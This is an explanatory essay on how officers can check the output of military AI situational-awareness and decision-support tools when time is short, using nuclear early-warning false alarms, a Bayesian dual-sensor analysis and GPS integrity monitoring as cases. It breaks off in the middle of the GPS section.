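# Checking military AI situational-awareness tools when there is no time for an independent check

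## What these tools do and what an independent check is

Military situational-awareness tools gather reports from sensors, databases and people and turn them into a picture of who and what is in an area. Many also recommend what to do. They are a type of decision-support system, which is software that informs or advises the person who formally makes the decision. Armed forces have used such systems since the 1970s, according to *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026), a paper on military uses of AI. The early ones relied on intricate decision trees, while current ones learn patterns from large amounts of data.

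In June 2026 the United States Department of War launched Agent Network. Its AI agents (programs that pursue a goal over many steps and choose tools and sources as they go) will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options. The department promised rigorous testing and oversight. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) examined whether existing test methods can support such promises, and concluded that these methods support only narrow claims about what such a system will do once in use.

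That leaves much of the checking to the people who use the tool. They may have only minutes or seconds to do it, and sometimes they have no other source to consult.

### Perceiving, understanding, projecting

The standard account of situational awareness comes from the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley, who in 1988 divided it into three levels. *Situation Awareness Information Dominance & Information Warfare* (Endsley and Jones, 1997), a report for the US Air Force, applied the levels to combat. At level 1, a pilot perceives several aircraft and recognises them as enemy fighters. At level 2, the pilot understands what they mean, for instance that their spacing matches a known attack formation. At level 3, the pilot projects what they will do next, given where the pilot's own aircraft is heading. A novice may perceive everything an expert does but understand less of what it means.

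The levels matter for checking because claims at each level need different evidence. If a tool reports a vehicle at a crossroads, someone can look at the crossroads. If it reports that the vehicle belongs to a rocket unit, looking at it may not settle the question. If it predicts that the unit will fire tonight, no observation can confirm that before tonight. Some of this uncertainty would remain however much data the tool had. Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024) compare it to tossing a coin in *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*. Enough tosses can establish that the coin is fair, but not how it will land next.

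Endsley and Jones also hold that awareness exists only in a person's mind, so an officer can have a full database and still not understand the situation. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) adds that people who work with AI need to be aware of the AI system itself, including how well it is performing and whether the data behind its output are valid.

### From a lorry to a recommendation

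In an invented case, a lorry carrying water drives along a country road at dusk. A drone's camera and a ground radar both cover the road.

The camera records light as a grid of brightness values, and the drone stamps each image with the time, its position and the camera's angle. Dust or glare can spoil the image, but an operator will often notice. An error in the drone's clock or recorded position is harder to notice, because the image still looks sharp even though a lorry in it is mapped to the wrong road.

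The next step is detection, in which software uses a threshold to pick out the patches of the image that seem to contain an object. Lowering the threshold makes the software less likely to miss the lorry when it passes under trees, but more likely to mistake shadows for objects.

A classification model then assigns the object to a type, according to how closely it matches labelled examples in the model's training data, and attaches a score, such as "military truck, 0.85". The main risk at this step is a wrong label, which is more likely under distribution shift, a difference between the conditions in which a model was trained or tested and those in which people use it. Probasco and colleagues illustrate this with overhead images of Houston, Russia and Germany. A model that learned to find flooded buildings in Houston would not necessarily find them in the other two landscapes. The score gives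 limited protection because it comes from the same model as the label. A score of 0.85 means "right 85 times in 100" only if tests under similar conditions have shown that labels with that score are right that often.

Sensor fusion combines data from several sensors into one estimate or one displayed object. The software has to work out that the lorry on camera and the moving echo on radar are the same object. It also links successive sightings into a track, which records one object's position, movement and assigned identity. The software can swap the identities of two vehicles that cross at a junction, so that a lorry drives off labelled as the armoured vehicle it just passed. It can also count one informant's report as two confirmations if the report reaches the database by two routes.

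Fusion can go well beyond estimating position. Steinberg's *A Model for Situation and Threat Assessment* uses the widely used JDL data fusion model, in which level 2 is situation assessment and level 3 is impact assessment, including threats. These levels are close to Endsley's upper two. Software that works at these levels does part of the understanding and projecting that the pilot did in the earlier example.

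The officer ultimately sees a symbol on a map. Its position may be forty seconds old, the range of other possible positions is no longer shown, and its identity may be a guess that isn't marked as one. Richard and colleagues describe a hypothetical system that maintains a naval task group's picture from one watch to the next. It passes its own earlier inferences to the relieving officer along with the observations, and the officer cannot tell which are which.

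Some tools also recommend an action. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) contrasts two outputs about a vehicle in its own observations at the start of *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, a report Arthur Holland Michel wrote for it. One output describes the vehicle as an armoured fighting vehicle. The other gives 85% confidence that it is an enemy battle tank and advises a strike with long-range artillery. That advice depends on the description and on further assumptions about the threat, the surroundings and the commander's aims. If a map in the system puts a civilian building in the wrong place, the estimate of harm to civilians will also be wrong, even if every step in identifying the vehicle worked.

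Holland Michel calls this a cascading error, in which a small failure early in a fast, tightly linked process carries through every later function. As a rough calculation, suppose that each of the six steps (signal, detection, classification, fusion, symbol, recommendation) is right 97% of the time, that errors are unrelated, and that no step repairs another's mistakes. The whole chain is then right 0.97⁶ of the time, or about 83%. In a real chain, a later step may catch an earlier error, but it may also reinforce it. Richard and colleagues note that when AI agents pass results to one another, an error can gain authority each time an agent relays it.

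### Who keeps the decision

Once someone activates an autonomous weapon, it selects and attacks targets itself, whereas a decision-support system produces output that a person is free to accept, revise or reject. *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026) argues that debate has concentrated on autonomous weapons and neglected equally urgent problems with decision-support systems.

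US policy follows the same division. The Pentagon's main rule on lethal autonomy, Directive 3000.09, covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons but not systems that analyse intelligence or generate target recommendations. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, attribute this neglect to a mistaken presumption that such systems preserve human judgement because a person still authorises the use of force. They argue that the system shapes the choice before the person sees it.

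The two kinds of system are technically similar. Holland Michel points out that the same target-recognition software could serve in either. The lorry's path from signal to classification might be identical in both. They differ in the last step, where a decision-support system relies on a person to catch earlier errors. Richard and colleagues say that person needs an accurate idea of what the system is doing, the authority to intervene, and the time to do so. People can formally hold the decision and still lack any of these. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting loss of control over AI, adds that oversight breaks down when people cannot access the underlying data or when their institution rewards speed over verification.

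### Checking before, during and after use

Some software is easy to check at any time. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) gives the example of a flight planner that calculates a route from fuel, weight and weather. A reviewer can confirm the route because the planner's logic is open and the same inputs always produce the same result. An AI targeting tool instead makes probabilistic recommendations, and its user has to recognise when the tool is operating outside the conditions its makers expected.

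Before a tool is fielded, testers can compare its output with the truth, because they put the lorry on the road themselves. Stone Soup, a software library for tracking, includes measures of the distance between a track and the object's true position, the error in the track's velocity, and how often the object's track number changes. All of these measures need a true position for comparison, which nobody has in combat.

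A test before fielding therefore yields an error rate, but an officer cannot tell from that rate whether the output on the screen is an error. Amoroso and colleagues make this point about missile warning, where a detector with excellent test results can still produce a rare false alarm. Test results can also become outdated, because a system that stores its past inputs and inferences can change its behaviour while its software version stays the same. Richard and colleagues observe that, under current practice, nobody then has a reason to test it again.

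Checks during use test a particular output. An operator can point a second sensor at the object, or send a radio challenge that a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer (identification friend or foe, or IFF). A runtime monitor, software that tracks another system while it runs, may raise an alarm when the output looks unreliable. These are the only checks that can stop a particular mistake before anyone acts on it, and the only ones that use time needed for the decision.

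After the event, investigators can often establish the truth from daylight images, wreckage and witnesses. This comes too late for the lorry's driver, but it can show how often the tool errs under real conditions, which no test range can fully reproduce. It requires someone to have kept the provenance of each output, meaning the record of where the information came from and what happened to it on the way. Without that record, an investigator may confirm that the vehicle was a lorry but never learn which step caused the misidentification.

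### What makes a check independent

The ICRC asks for systems that let users cross-check an output against another source of information. This is sensible, but a second source helps only if it is likely to be right when the tool is wrong. An independent check is a test of a tool's output against a source that would not be wrong for the same reason as the tool.

A second analyst who looks at the same screen is an independent check on the first analyst but hardly any check on the tool. The second analyst may catch a misread symbol or a mistyped coordinate, since two people seldom make the same mistake at the same time. But if the classification model has labelled a water lorry as a rocket launcher, both analysts will see a rocket launcher.

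A second algorithm fed by the same camera does somewhat better. If its makers used different training data, it may label the lorry correctly where the first model failed. The two models' agreement is weaker evidence the more their training data overlap. No algorithm can recover what the camera did not record, so glare, a convincing decoy or a wrong position stamp on the image will mislead both. Engineers call this a common-cause error, in which one fault makes several sources wrong together, so their agreement proves little.

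Checking the camera against a radar removes more of the shared causes of error. The radar measures reflected radio waves, so dusk and glare do not affect it, and if it has its own clock and position data, it can expose an error in the drone's. The two sensors are still not fully independent, because both may feed the same fusion software, which can attach the radar's echo to the wrong vehicle. An enemy can also build a decoy that matches a real vehicle in both shape and radar echo.

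The radar might confirm that a large metal object is moving along the road at 50 kilometres an hour, but that would be true of both the water lorry and the rocket launcher. It has checked the object's position and speed but not its identity, which is the disputed part. A useful check must be free of the fault in question and able to give a different answer if the tool is wrong about the disputed point. Calling a sensor "independent" therefore makes little sense without saying which error it is independent of. How much agreement between two sensors should raise confidence is a matter of probability, and nuclear early warning is the clearest case.

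### The time budget

A good check is of no use if it finishes too late. The time budget is what remains for checking after everything else has taken its share:

**time available − processing − decision − action ≥ time for the check**

Suppose a radar picks up an unknown drone 6 kilometres from a base, approaching at 50 metres a second. The defenders have to stop it before it comes within 1 kilometre, which gives them 100 seconds. The tool needs 10 seconds to track and classify the drone, the officer needs 20 to decide, and the interceptor needs 40 to launch and reach the drone, which leaves 30 seconds for an independent check.

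There is time to turn a camera towards the drone and identify it, which takes 25 seconds, but not to telephone the neighbouring unit and ask whether the drone is theirs, which takes 90 seconds. If the radar had first detected the drone at 4.5 kilometres, there would have been 70 seconds in total and no time left for any check.

The numbers are invented, but the example shows what affects whether a check fits in the time available. Work done in advance can shorten it. If the neighbouring unit had already sent in its flight plans, the 90-second call might become a 2-second search. Some steps can also overlap, as when the crew readies the interceptor while the camera turns. A check can contradict the tool, so its total time must include the time needed to resolve the disagreement. If the camera shows what looks like a friendly drone, the officer has 5 seconds to decide which source to believe.

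Faster software does not automatically give people more time to decide either. If an older system took 40 seconds to process the data and the new one takes 10, the new one saves 30 seconds, but the camera check uses 25 of them. Amoroso and colleagues make this argument against the hope that AI will give leaders more time to respond to a nuclear warning. They argue that the stakes oblige leaders to verify the machine's output, that its opacity makes verification slower, and that the extra work may take as long as the time saved, or longer. Whether it does depends on how long the check takes, and they offer no measurements.

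They also distinguish two causes of the time shortage. In nuclear warning, time is inherently short because a missile typically takes less than 30 minutes from launch to impact. In other settings, superiors create the shortage by pressing people to keep pace with the machine's output or by judging them on how much of it they approve. Their example of this is the Israeli military's reported use of target-generating systems in Gaza.

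One way to tell inherent from induced scarcity of time is to ask what would happen if the officer took ten minutes longer. In the first setting the missile may land, while in the second the day's list of targets would be shorter. Inherent scarcity can be addressed by earlier detection, faster checks or work done in advance, whereas a commander can relieve induced scarcity by changing the order.

Many cases fall in between. Rosen and Anderson-Samways imagine a target that is about to move, where the deadline is real but missing it means losing an opportunity, and a commander may decide to accept that loss. The ICRC notes that armed forces already recognise such "tactical patience" as a way to reduce civilian casualties. But Endsley and Jones warn that in battle a long delay can be worse than acting on partial information, and that old data lose their value as the situation changes.

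### When the tool is the only view

Even a careful operator can miss a tool's mistakes. Endsley and Jones explain that information passes from the world to the technical system, from the system to the display, and from the display to the person, and some can be lost at each step. The operator's attention helps only with the step from the display to the person.

If the screen shows the same red symbol for a rocket launcher and a misclassified water lorry, an officer cannot tell them apart by studying the screen for longer. Zooming in or asking the tool for its confidence still relies on the same data and the same model. The problem can be worse with an agentic system, because it may also choose which sensors to consult. Richard and colleagues describe one that decides for itself where the gaps in a maritime picture are and then fills them, so a gap it fails to recognise will not be shown as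 a gap.

People use outside knowledge to judge what the screen shows, so they will question a lorry in the middle of a lake or a ship moving at 200 knots. But if an error fits with everything else they know, they cannot detect it from the display alone.

Whether people look for another source depends largely on how confident they feel. Endsley and Jones observe that someone who knows their picture of the situation is poor will tend to hold back and gather more information. They consider it most dangerous when someone has a poor picture but high confidence in it, because that person is likely to act boldly and draw others along. A map symbol that shows no sign of doubt encourages this misplaced confidence.

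Automation bias is a different failing. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) defines it as a tendency to rely too much on an automated system, which can lead people to favour its output even when other information contradicts it. Amoroso and colleagues likewise describe deferring to a system despite warning signals or contrary information that the person could have retrieved. In both accounts, the person has or could get evidence that contradicts the system. An officer who hears a pilot report a water lorry by radio and still trusts the red symbol may be showing automation bias, and training might help. An officer who approves the same strike with no radio or other source is not showing that bias, and needs another source.

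Amoroso and colleagues suggest several reasons why people defer. One is a habit the psychologist Daniel Kahneman called "what you see is all there is", in which people build the best story they can from the information in front of them and ignore what is missing. An operator can easily see a list of targets, but finding reasons to doubt an entry takes effort. Blame also encourages people to defer, because an operator who wrongly overrides the system will be held personally responsible, while one who follows bad advice can blame the machine. Experiments can test how strong the tendency to defer is and what weakens it.

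## Nuclear early warning: false alarms and the rule of two kinds of sensor

Nuclear early warning is inherently short of time. A long-range missile lands about half an hour after launch, or sooner if it comes from a submarine near the coast. In that time, a warning system has to detect the missile, officers have to work out whether the warning is real, and a head of state may have to decide whether to fire back.

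### Two kinds of sensor, two routes to the commander

Both superpowers responded by building two layers of sensors. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two US senators to the Senate Armed Services Committee, describes the American layers. Infrared satellites detect the heat of a burning rocket motor shortly after launch. Ground radars then detect the missile itself, within minutes if it came from a submarine and several minutes later if it came from a Soviet silo. Warning officers look for confirmation of an attack from sensors that work on different physical principles, a practice they call dual phenomenology.

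The rule is useful because each kind of sensor has its own false alarms. Sunlight on a cloud can look like a rocket motor to an infrared sensor, but it gives a radar nothing to track. A spent rocket stage falling out of orbit returns a strong radar echo but has no burning motor. In October 1979 a radar at Mount Hebo picked up such a stage and generated a false launch report. In 1960 a radar in Greenland generated a false report of a missile attack from echoes off the moon, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents.

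The satellites compare each heat source with the recorded signatures of earlier Soviet launches. Satellites sensitive enough to catch every launch also react to other things on the ground and in the air. Hart and Goldwater counted 78 conferences in 1979, and 69 more in the first half of 1980, at which duty officers evaluated a possible threat to North America. Over the same 18 months there were 3,703 routine conferences about other detections and changes to the sensors. If officers could not rule out a threat at this first stage, as happened four times, they called a threat assessment conference, which brought in people as senior as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The last stage, a missile attack conference, would have included the president, and nobody had ever called one.

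The Soviet Union planned a similar arrangement. A 1972 draft design combined early-warning satellites with a second layer of radars, which used different physical principles (Podvig, *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System*, 2002). In the United States, the practice continued after the Cold War. Hayes's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (2026) describes US warning procedures from 2011 that rated coverage by what infrared sensors and radars could each detect, though newer procedures may have replaced them.

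The two American false alarms below depended instead on the route that data took from the sensors to the commanders. The North American Air Defense Command (NORAD), a joint US and Canadian headquarters in Colorado, processed data from all the sensors and sent the results to three other command posts, including the Pentagon's command centre and the Strategic Air Command, which ran the nuclear bombers. The satellites and the newest submarine-warning radars also sent their data straight to all four posts. An officer at Strategic Air Command therefore had two displays of a submarine attack, one computed at NORAD and one that bypassed it. The older radars that would confirm a launch from Soviet territory reported only to NORAD, so officers at the other posts saw their data only after NORAD had processed it.

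### November 1979: a test scenario on the live display

On 9 November 1979, NORAD's screens showed a mass Soviet attack. According to the National Security Archive, they displayed 1,400 missiles, more than 200 of them submarine-launched.

The attack was a test scenario. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's audit office, found that someone had accidentally fed the test data into the live warning computers. Newspapers reported that a staff member had loaded the wrong tape. The National Security Archive calls that a distortion. It says that software simulating an attack was being used to test the computers, and that its output passed into the regular display for reasons nobody could explain. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that engineers could not reproduce the exact failure.

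The picture was designed to resemble an all-out attack, so nothing about it looked wrong. As Wright points out in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (2015), the warning also appeared in more than one place, so it did not look like a local glitch. But the screens at Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon were showing NORAD's output, so their agreement with NORAD's screen showed that the communication lines worked and added no evidence of an attack.

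The direct line from the sensors exposed the error. Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained this to President Jimmy Carter in a report attached to Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979), a White House memorandum. Within 60 seconds, officers at Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon had noticed anomalies that a real mass attack could not have produced. The satellites and radars were working normally, but the satellites showed no launches and the radars had detected no submarine-launched missiles.

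Brown wrote that officers conclusively judged the threat false less than six minutes after the first alarm. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* reports that NORAD reached a confident assessment eight minutes after the test data appeared. Either figure is a large share of the time available if the nearest missiles come from submarines. While officers were checking, ten fighters and the president's airborne command post took off, though the president was not aboard.

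GAO reported that the Air Force then spent $16 million on a separate test centre, so that nobody would need to run simulated attacks on the live computers.

### June 1980: twos in place of zeros

At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, the display at Strategic Air Command showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. The staff telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of a launch. The duty controller nevertheless sent the alert crews to their aircraft to start the engines. The display then cleared, but later it showed missiles from Soviet territory. After that, the Pentagon's display showed an attack from submarines.

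Hart and Goldwater report that all these indications came over the circuit from NORAD rather than directly from a sensor. All the command posts concluded within minutes that the data were false, because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow the sequence of a real attack, and the numbers differed between posts.

Investigators traced the fault to a chip in the equipment that put NORAD's results into messages. The National Security Archive gives the chip's price as 46 cents. To show that its lines were open, NORAD constantly sent a message in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. The chip randomly replaced some zeros with twos. NORAD's own screens stayed correct throughout, and none showed the outgoing messages.

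The telephone call worked because NORAD's staff were looking at data from before the point where the fault entered. In November 1979, the same call would at first have confirmed the attack, because the false data were inside NORAD's computers and on its staff's screens. A call to NORAD could check whether a warning had been transmitted correctly but not whether the data behind it had been processed correctly. The direct sensor lines could check both.

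Three days later, NORAD deliberately reproduced the fault by running the equipment in the same configuration. The White House memorandum *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980) records that Strategic Air Command again received warnings of an attack and that some of its crews started their engines.

In response, NORAD stopped using blank attack warnings to test its lines, installed a display of its outgoing messages, and added software to compare each message with the data that went into it. Strategic Air Command had required its duty officer to alert the bomber force at any indication of an attack. It changed this so that, under most conditions, the officer first had to compare NORAD's data with data received directly from the sensors. Even so, GAO told Congress in 1985 that false events had not stopped.

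Hart and Goldwater defended the decision to start the bombers' engines. It protected the aircraft without launching anything, and the crews could switch the engines off again. Officers are under less time pressure if they can take reversible steps like this while they check a warning and hold back the irreversible ones. Reversible steps still carry some risk, because an adversary may be watching. After the November alarm, the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to Carter that the error was "fraught with a tremendous danger". When journalists asked whether a US alert could set off Soviet warning systems and start a chain reaction, a US defence official would not rule it out.

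One story from these months, told in a memoir by Robert Gates, who later became defence secretary, shows how little time there may be for a check. William Odom, who wrote the 1979 memorandum, telephoned Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles. Brzezinski knew that the president would have three to seven minutes to order retaliation, and asked for confirmation. Odom called back to report 2,200 missiles. One minute before Brzezinski meant to wake the president, Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems had reported no launches. The National Security Archive links the story to the alarm of November 1979, while Kimball (2019) dates the call to 3 June 1980. On either date, Brzezinski held off calling the president because other systems had reported no launches.

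### September 1983: sunlight on clouds

In the American cases the sensors were right and the computers behind them were wrong. In the Soviet case the sensor itself was wrong.

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at the centre near Moscow that assessed warnings from Soviet satellites. A siren sounded and a screen lit up with the word "launch". Petrov told the BBC, in *Stanislav Petrov* (2013), that the system rated the alert's reliability as "highest". Within minutes it had reported five American missiles.

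The most likely cause was sunlight, according to *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2001). The satellite viewed the American missile fields at a grazing angle, which its designers had chosen so that the atmosphere would absorb stray infrared light. But near the autumn equinox, the sun, the satellite and a missile base in Montana lined up. High clouds over the base, above most of the absorbing air, could then reflect sunlight toward the satellite. As different clouds reflected the light, the system counted more launches. Five reports looked like stronger evidence than one, although they all had the same cause.

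Petrov also recalled that an alert had to pass 28 or 29 levels of checking before it reached the screen. If those levels all used the same satellite's data, passing them could not have shown whether the bright points were rocket motors. He was suspicious because the alert had passed them so cleanly.

The satellites had entered service that year and were meant to give Soviet leaders perhaps 30 minutes of warning, compared with at most 15 from the radars alone. The Los Angeles Times' *Russian who ‘saved the world’ recalls his decision as 50/50* (2015) reported that Petrov knew the radars had not confirmed a launch and considered them more reliable than the satellites. But a note printed with Forden and colleagues' article puts Petrov's decision less than five minutes after the first alarm. Missiles from Montana would not yet have risen into the radars' view, so the radars would have shown nothing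 even if the attack had been real.

Petrov therefore had to rely mainly on other knowledge. He knew the system was new and flawed, and he believed the United States would start a war only with a massive strike. He reported a malfunction to the army's headquarters, though he privately put the odds of a false alarm at 50–50. He had no real confirmation until 23 minutes later, when nothing had exploded.

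Sources disagree about how close this came to war. The BBC says Soviet protocol was to retaliate for a nuclear attack. Vladimir Dvorkin, a retired general and expert on Russia's nuclear forces, told the Associated Press that the leadership would have waited for the radars in any case. If Dvorkin is right, the rule of two kinds of sensor would still have applied even if Petrov had reported an attack. Waiting for the radars would have left the leaders about a quarter of an hour to act on a real attack, and nobody can say how firmly they would have kept to the rule in those weeks. Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner that month, and Moscow feared that a coming NATO exercise was cover for an invasion.

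The following year the Soviet Union apparently assigned a satellite in a different orbit to watch the same missile fields. Forden and colleagues explain that sunlight could not dazzle both satellites at once. The new satellite used the same physics as the old one, so it did not provide dual phenomenology, but it was an independent check against this error. The check was also quick, because the new satellite could see a launch as early as the first could.

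### What one alarm is worth, and what two are worth

The value of a second sensor follows from Bayes' rule, which gives the chance that an attack is real once an alarm has sounded:

**chance of attack given an alarm = (p × d) ÷ (p × d + (1 − p) × f)**

Here *p* is the chance of an attack as judged before the alarm, *d* is the chance that the sensor detects a real attack, and *f* is the chance that it raises an alarm when there is no attack. Suppose that on any given occasion *p* is 1 in 10 million, *d* is 99%, and *f* is 1 in 10,000. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the true value of *p*.

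In a hypothetical 10 billion occasions, a real attack is under way on 1,000. The sensor detects 990 of these attacks and gives about 1 million false alarms on the other occasions. About 0.1% of its alarms (990 out of roughly 1,001,000) therefore indicate a real attack. The sensor is very accurate, but attacks are so rare that false alarms outnumber real ones by about a thousand to one.

A second sensor that has the same error rates, and makes mistakes independently of the first, would detect 99% of the 990 real attacks, or about 980. It would also give a false alarm in 1 in 10,000 of the first sensor's million false alarms, or 100. When both sensors sound, the attack is therefore real in 980 of 1,080 cases, or about 91%.

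That jump from 0.1% to 91% holds only if the sensors' errors are unrelated. Suppose one in ten of the first sensor's false alarms has a cause that also triggers a false alarm in the second, such as a fault in shared software or a fake signal that an enemy sends to several receivers at once. Both sensors would then give false alarms together about 100,000 times, against the same 980 real attacks, so the chance of a real attack after two alarms would be only about 1%.

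| Share of the first sensor's false alarms whose cause also fools the second | Chance of a real attack when both sound |
|---|---|
| None | 91% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 83% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 47% |
| 1 in 10 | 1% |
| All | 0.1% |

The last row describes the screens at Strategic Air Command in November 1979. Any false attack in NORAD's computers would also appear there, so the second screen did not change the odds. The rows above it are more worrying for a designer, because a shared cause behind only one false alarm in a thousand roughly halves the value of the two-sensor rule. A better second sensor does not help much. If one in ten false alarms has a shared cause, the answer stays at about 1% even when the second sensor makes no mistakes of its own.

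By the same calculation, if the first sensor gives an alarm and an independent second sensor does not, the chance of an attack falls from about 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 100,000. Officers drew this inference in 1979 and 1980 when the direct lines showed nothing. It holds only if the second sensor would have detected the missiles by then. In Petrov's case, the radars could not have detected missiles in the first five minutes, so the lack of a radar alarm should have left the odds unchanged.

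An alarm is more likely to be real in a crisis, even if the equipment is the same. If the chance of an attack rises from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 10,000, a single alarm means a real attack about half the time. The political scientist Scott Sagan, whose work the National Security Archive discusses, argues that the alarms of 1979 and 1980 could have gone worse if they had come during serious tension with Moscow or during a Soviet missile test.

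Two sensors can also correctly confirm a missile launch without showing whether it is an attack. In March 1980 the Soviet Union fired four submarine-launched missiles as part of troop training. One had an early flight path that could have ended in the United States, and officers called a threat assessment conference. A second sensor would have confirmed that the missile was real, but officers needed to track it for longer to learn where it was going.

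Armed forces also do not apply the two-sensor rule in every case. Hayes reports that the 2011 procedures make an exception for shorter-range missiles aimed at troops abroad. These arrive so quickly that commanders prefer a fast warning to a certain one and accept more false reports. Soldiers lose little by taking shelter unnecessarily. But the same satellites and ground stations serve both kinds of warning, and Hayes worries that an error at the regional level could now reach higher levels in seconds.

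### Whether AI would buy time

Supporters of AI in early warning expect it to reduce errors and give leaders more time to decide. There are good reasons to expect fewer errors. Telling a rocket motor from a sunlit cloud is a classification problem, and Forden and colleagues noted that by 2000 the Russians had more than 15 years of recorded natural phenomena to design against. In the example above, if better software cut the first sensor's false alarms tenfold, the chance that a single alarm meant a real attack would rise from 0.1% to 1%. With two independent alarms, the chance would be 99%.

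The workload has also grown. Hayes cites 6 to 20 missiles on an uneventful shift at the main US satellite-warning base, but there have been hundreds of launches in a day during recent wars. Software that sorts launches could let officers focus more on the ambiguous ones. It could also continuously compare the direct sensor lines with the processed display, although a simple rule would do that without machine learning.

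Training a model on past data has a particular weakness in early warning. The alignment of sun, cloud and satellite in 1983 was new to the people who ran the system, and would probably have been new to a model trained on their records. There are also no recordings of a real mass attack, so developers would have to train the model on simulated ones. The false data of November 1979 were such a simulation, so a model trained this way might well have classified them as an attack with high confidence.

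The second benefit is the one that Amoroso and colleagues doubt. Step by step, their argument is:

1. Leaders need part of the time before impact to judge what the attack is and whether a nuclear response would be lawful.
2. AI would process sensor data faster, so a warning would reach them sooner.
3. Good test results do not rule out a false detection on a particular night.
4. AI systems also make mistakes that a person would easily avoid, as researchers have shown by feeding them deliberately altered inputs.
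5. A false detection could lead to the unjustified use of nuclear weapons, so people must check whether each warning is true.
6. Checking may require some understanding of why the software raised the alarm, and its workings are opaque, which adds delay.
7. The time spent on checking may therefore cancel the time saved, or exceed it.

Most of these premises are hard to dispute, but the third and fifth also apply to existing systems. Officers had to verify the warnings of 1979 and 1980, which involved no AI. For the conclusion to follow, an AI warning must take longer to check than the warning it replaces, by at least as much time as the AI saves. The argument relies on the sixth premise for that difference, and whether that premise holds depends on how people check.

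Opacity will slow officers down if they check by asking why the software reached its answer, but it need not if they check another sensor. An officer can find out whether the radars have detected any missiles without understanding the satellite software. The 1979 alarm is encouraging because officers found the discrepancy in under a minute, before they had an explanation for it.

The radars also give reason to doubt the time saving. Suppose AI cuts the processing of satellite data from two minutes to ten seconds. Leaders would hear of the launch almost two minutes earlier, and could use that time to gather advisers and protect their forces. But on the Soviet figures from 1983, the radars could not detect the missiles until about 15 minutes before impact, however fast the satellite software ran. Leaders who insist on both sensors would therefore have no more time after confirmation than they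 would without AI.

To gain that time they would have to act on the satellites alone. In the invented example, a single sensor would need a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100 million to match the 91% that two sensors give. That is ten thousand times lower than the rate assumed at the start, and testers would need hundreds of millions of realistic trials to show that a system had reached that rate.

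AI could also weaken the second sensor as a check. If one model combined the satellite and radar data into a single threat assessment, an error in that model could affect the reading of both, much as happened with NORAD's computers in November 1979. Separate displays fed directly by each sensor would guard against this if officers still had time to look at them and the standing to disagree with the model.

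Official positions have concentrated on the launch decision, which comes after the warning. The United States and China said in a joint statement in 2024 that AI should not have the authority to launch nuclear weapons, and Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, describes nearly universal agreement on keeping a human in the loop for that decision. Amoroso and colleagues observe that the nuclear powers have not excluded AI from identifying launches, detecting preparations for a launch or selecting a response. Keating suggests that people picture the human in the loop as someone like Petrov, but Petrov had no authority to launch. His job was to judge whether a warning was true, and governments could automate that job while keeping a promise about launch authority.

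Hayes has proposed that nuclear-armed states share their warning procedures with one another. He calls this a minimum starting point for meeting their legal obligation to do everything possible to avoid a nuclear war.

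## Satellite navigation and ship tracking: automatic checks that finish in seconds

A pilot descending through cloud has even less time to check a display than the officers who handled the nuclear alarms. If the navigation receiver shows the aircraft 300 metres to one side of its true position, the pilot may not find out until the aircraft leaves the cloud. The receiver therefore tests its position automatically and warns the pilot if the test fails, a process called receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM).

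### How a receiver checks itself

A receiver for GPS, the American satellite-navigation system, measures how long each satellite's signal takes to arrive and converts that time into a distance. It needs four satellites because it has four unknowns: three coordinates and the error of its own clock. With only four measurements, the receiver cannot detect a fault, because some position will fit all four exactly even if one is wrong.

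A fifth satellite makes a test possible. If all five measurements are right, one position will fit them closely, but if one is badly wrong, usually no position will. The receiver still cannot identify the faulty satellite, because whichever one it leaves out, the other four will fit perfectly. With six satellites, it can leave out each in turn and test the remaining five, and only the group without the faulty satellite will fit. The National Academies' *The Global Positioning System* (1995) explains this logic. *Section 1. Navigation Aids*, pilot guidance from the FAA, the US aviation regulator, gives the same minimum numbers of satellites.

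A barometric altimeter can take the place of one satellite in the test, because it measures height from air pressure. The FAA warns pilots not to use GPS altitude for this purpose, because its large vertical errors would invalidate the test. Using it would also mean checking GPS partly against itself.

The test uses residuals, which are the differences between the measured distances and those implied by the best-fitting position. The receiver combines the residuals into one number and compares it with a threshold, which its designers choose based on how many false alarms they will tolerate.

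An invented one-dimensional example shows what the test can and cannot catch. Five instruments measure a vehicle's position along a straight road. The vehicle is really at 0 metres, and ordinary noise in each reading has a standard deviation of 5 metres. The best-fitting position is the average of the readings. The test value is the sum of the squared differences between each reading and that average, divided by 25 (the square of 5). Without a fault, this value exceeds 28.5 only about once in 100,000 tests, so 28.5 can serve as the threshold.

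| Case | Readings (metres) | Average | Test value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 3, −4, 2, −1, 0 | 0 | 1.2 | Passes |
| One reading 80 metres off | 3, −4, 2, −1, 80 | 16 | 206 | Alarm |
| All five readings 80 metres off | 83, 76, 82, 79, 80 | 80 | 1.2 | Passes |

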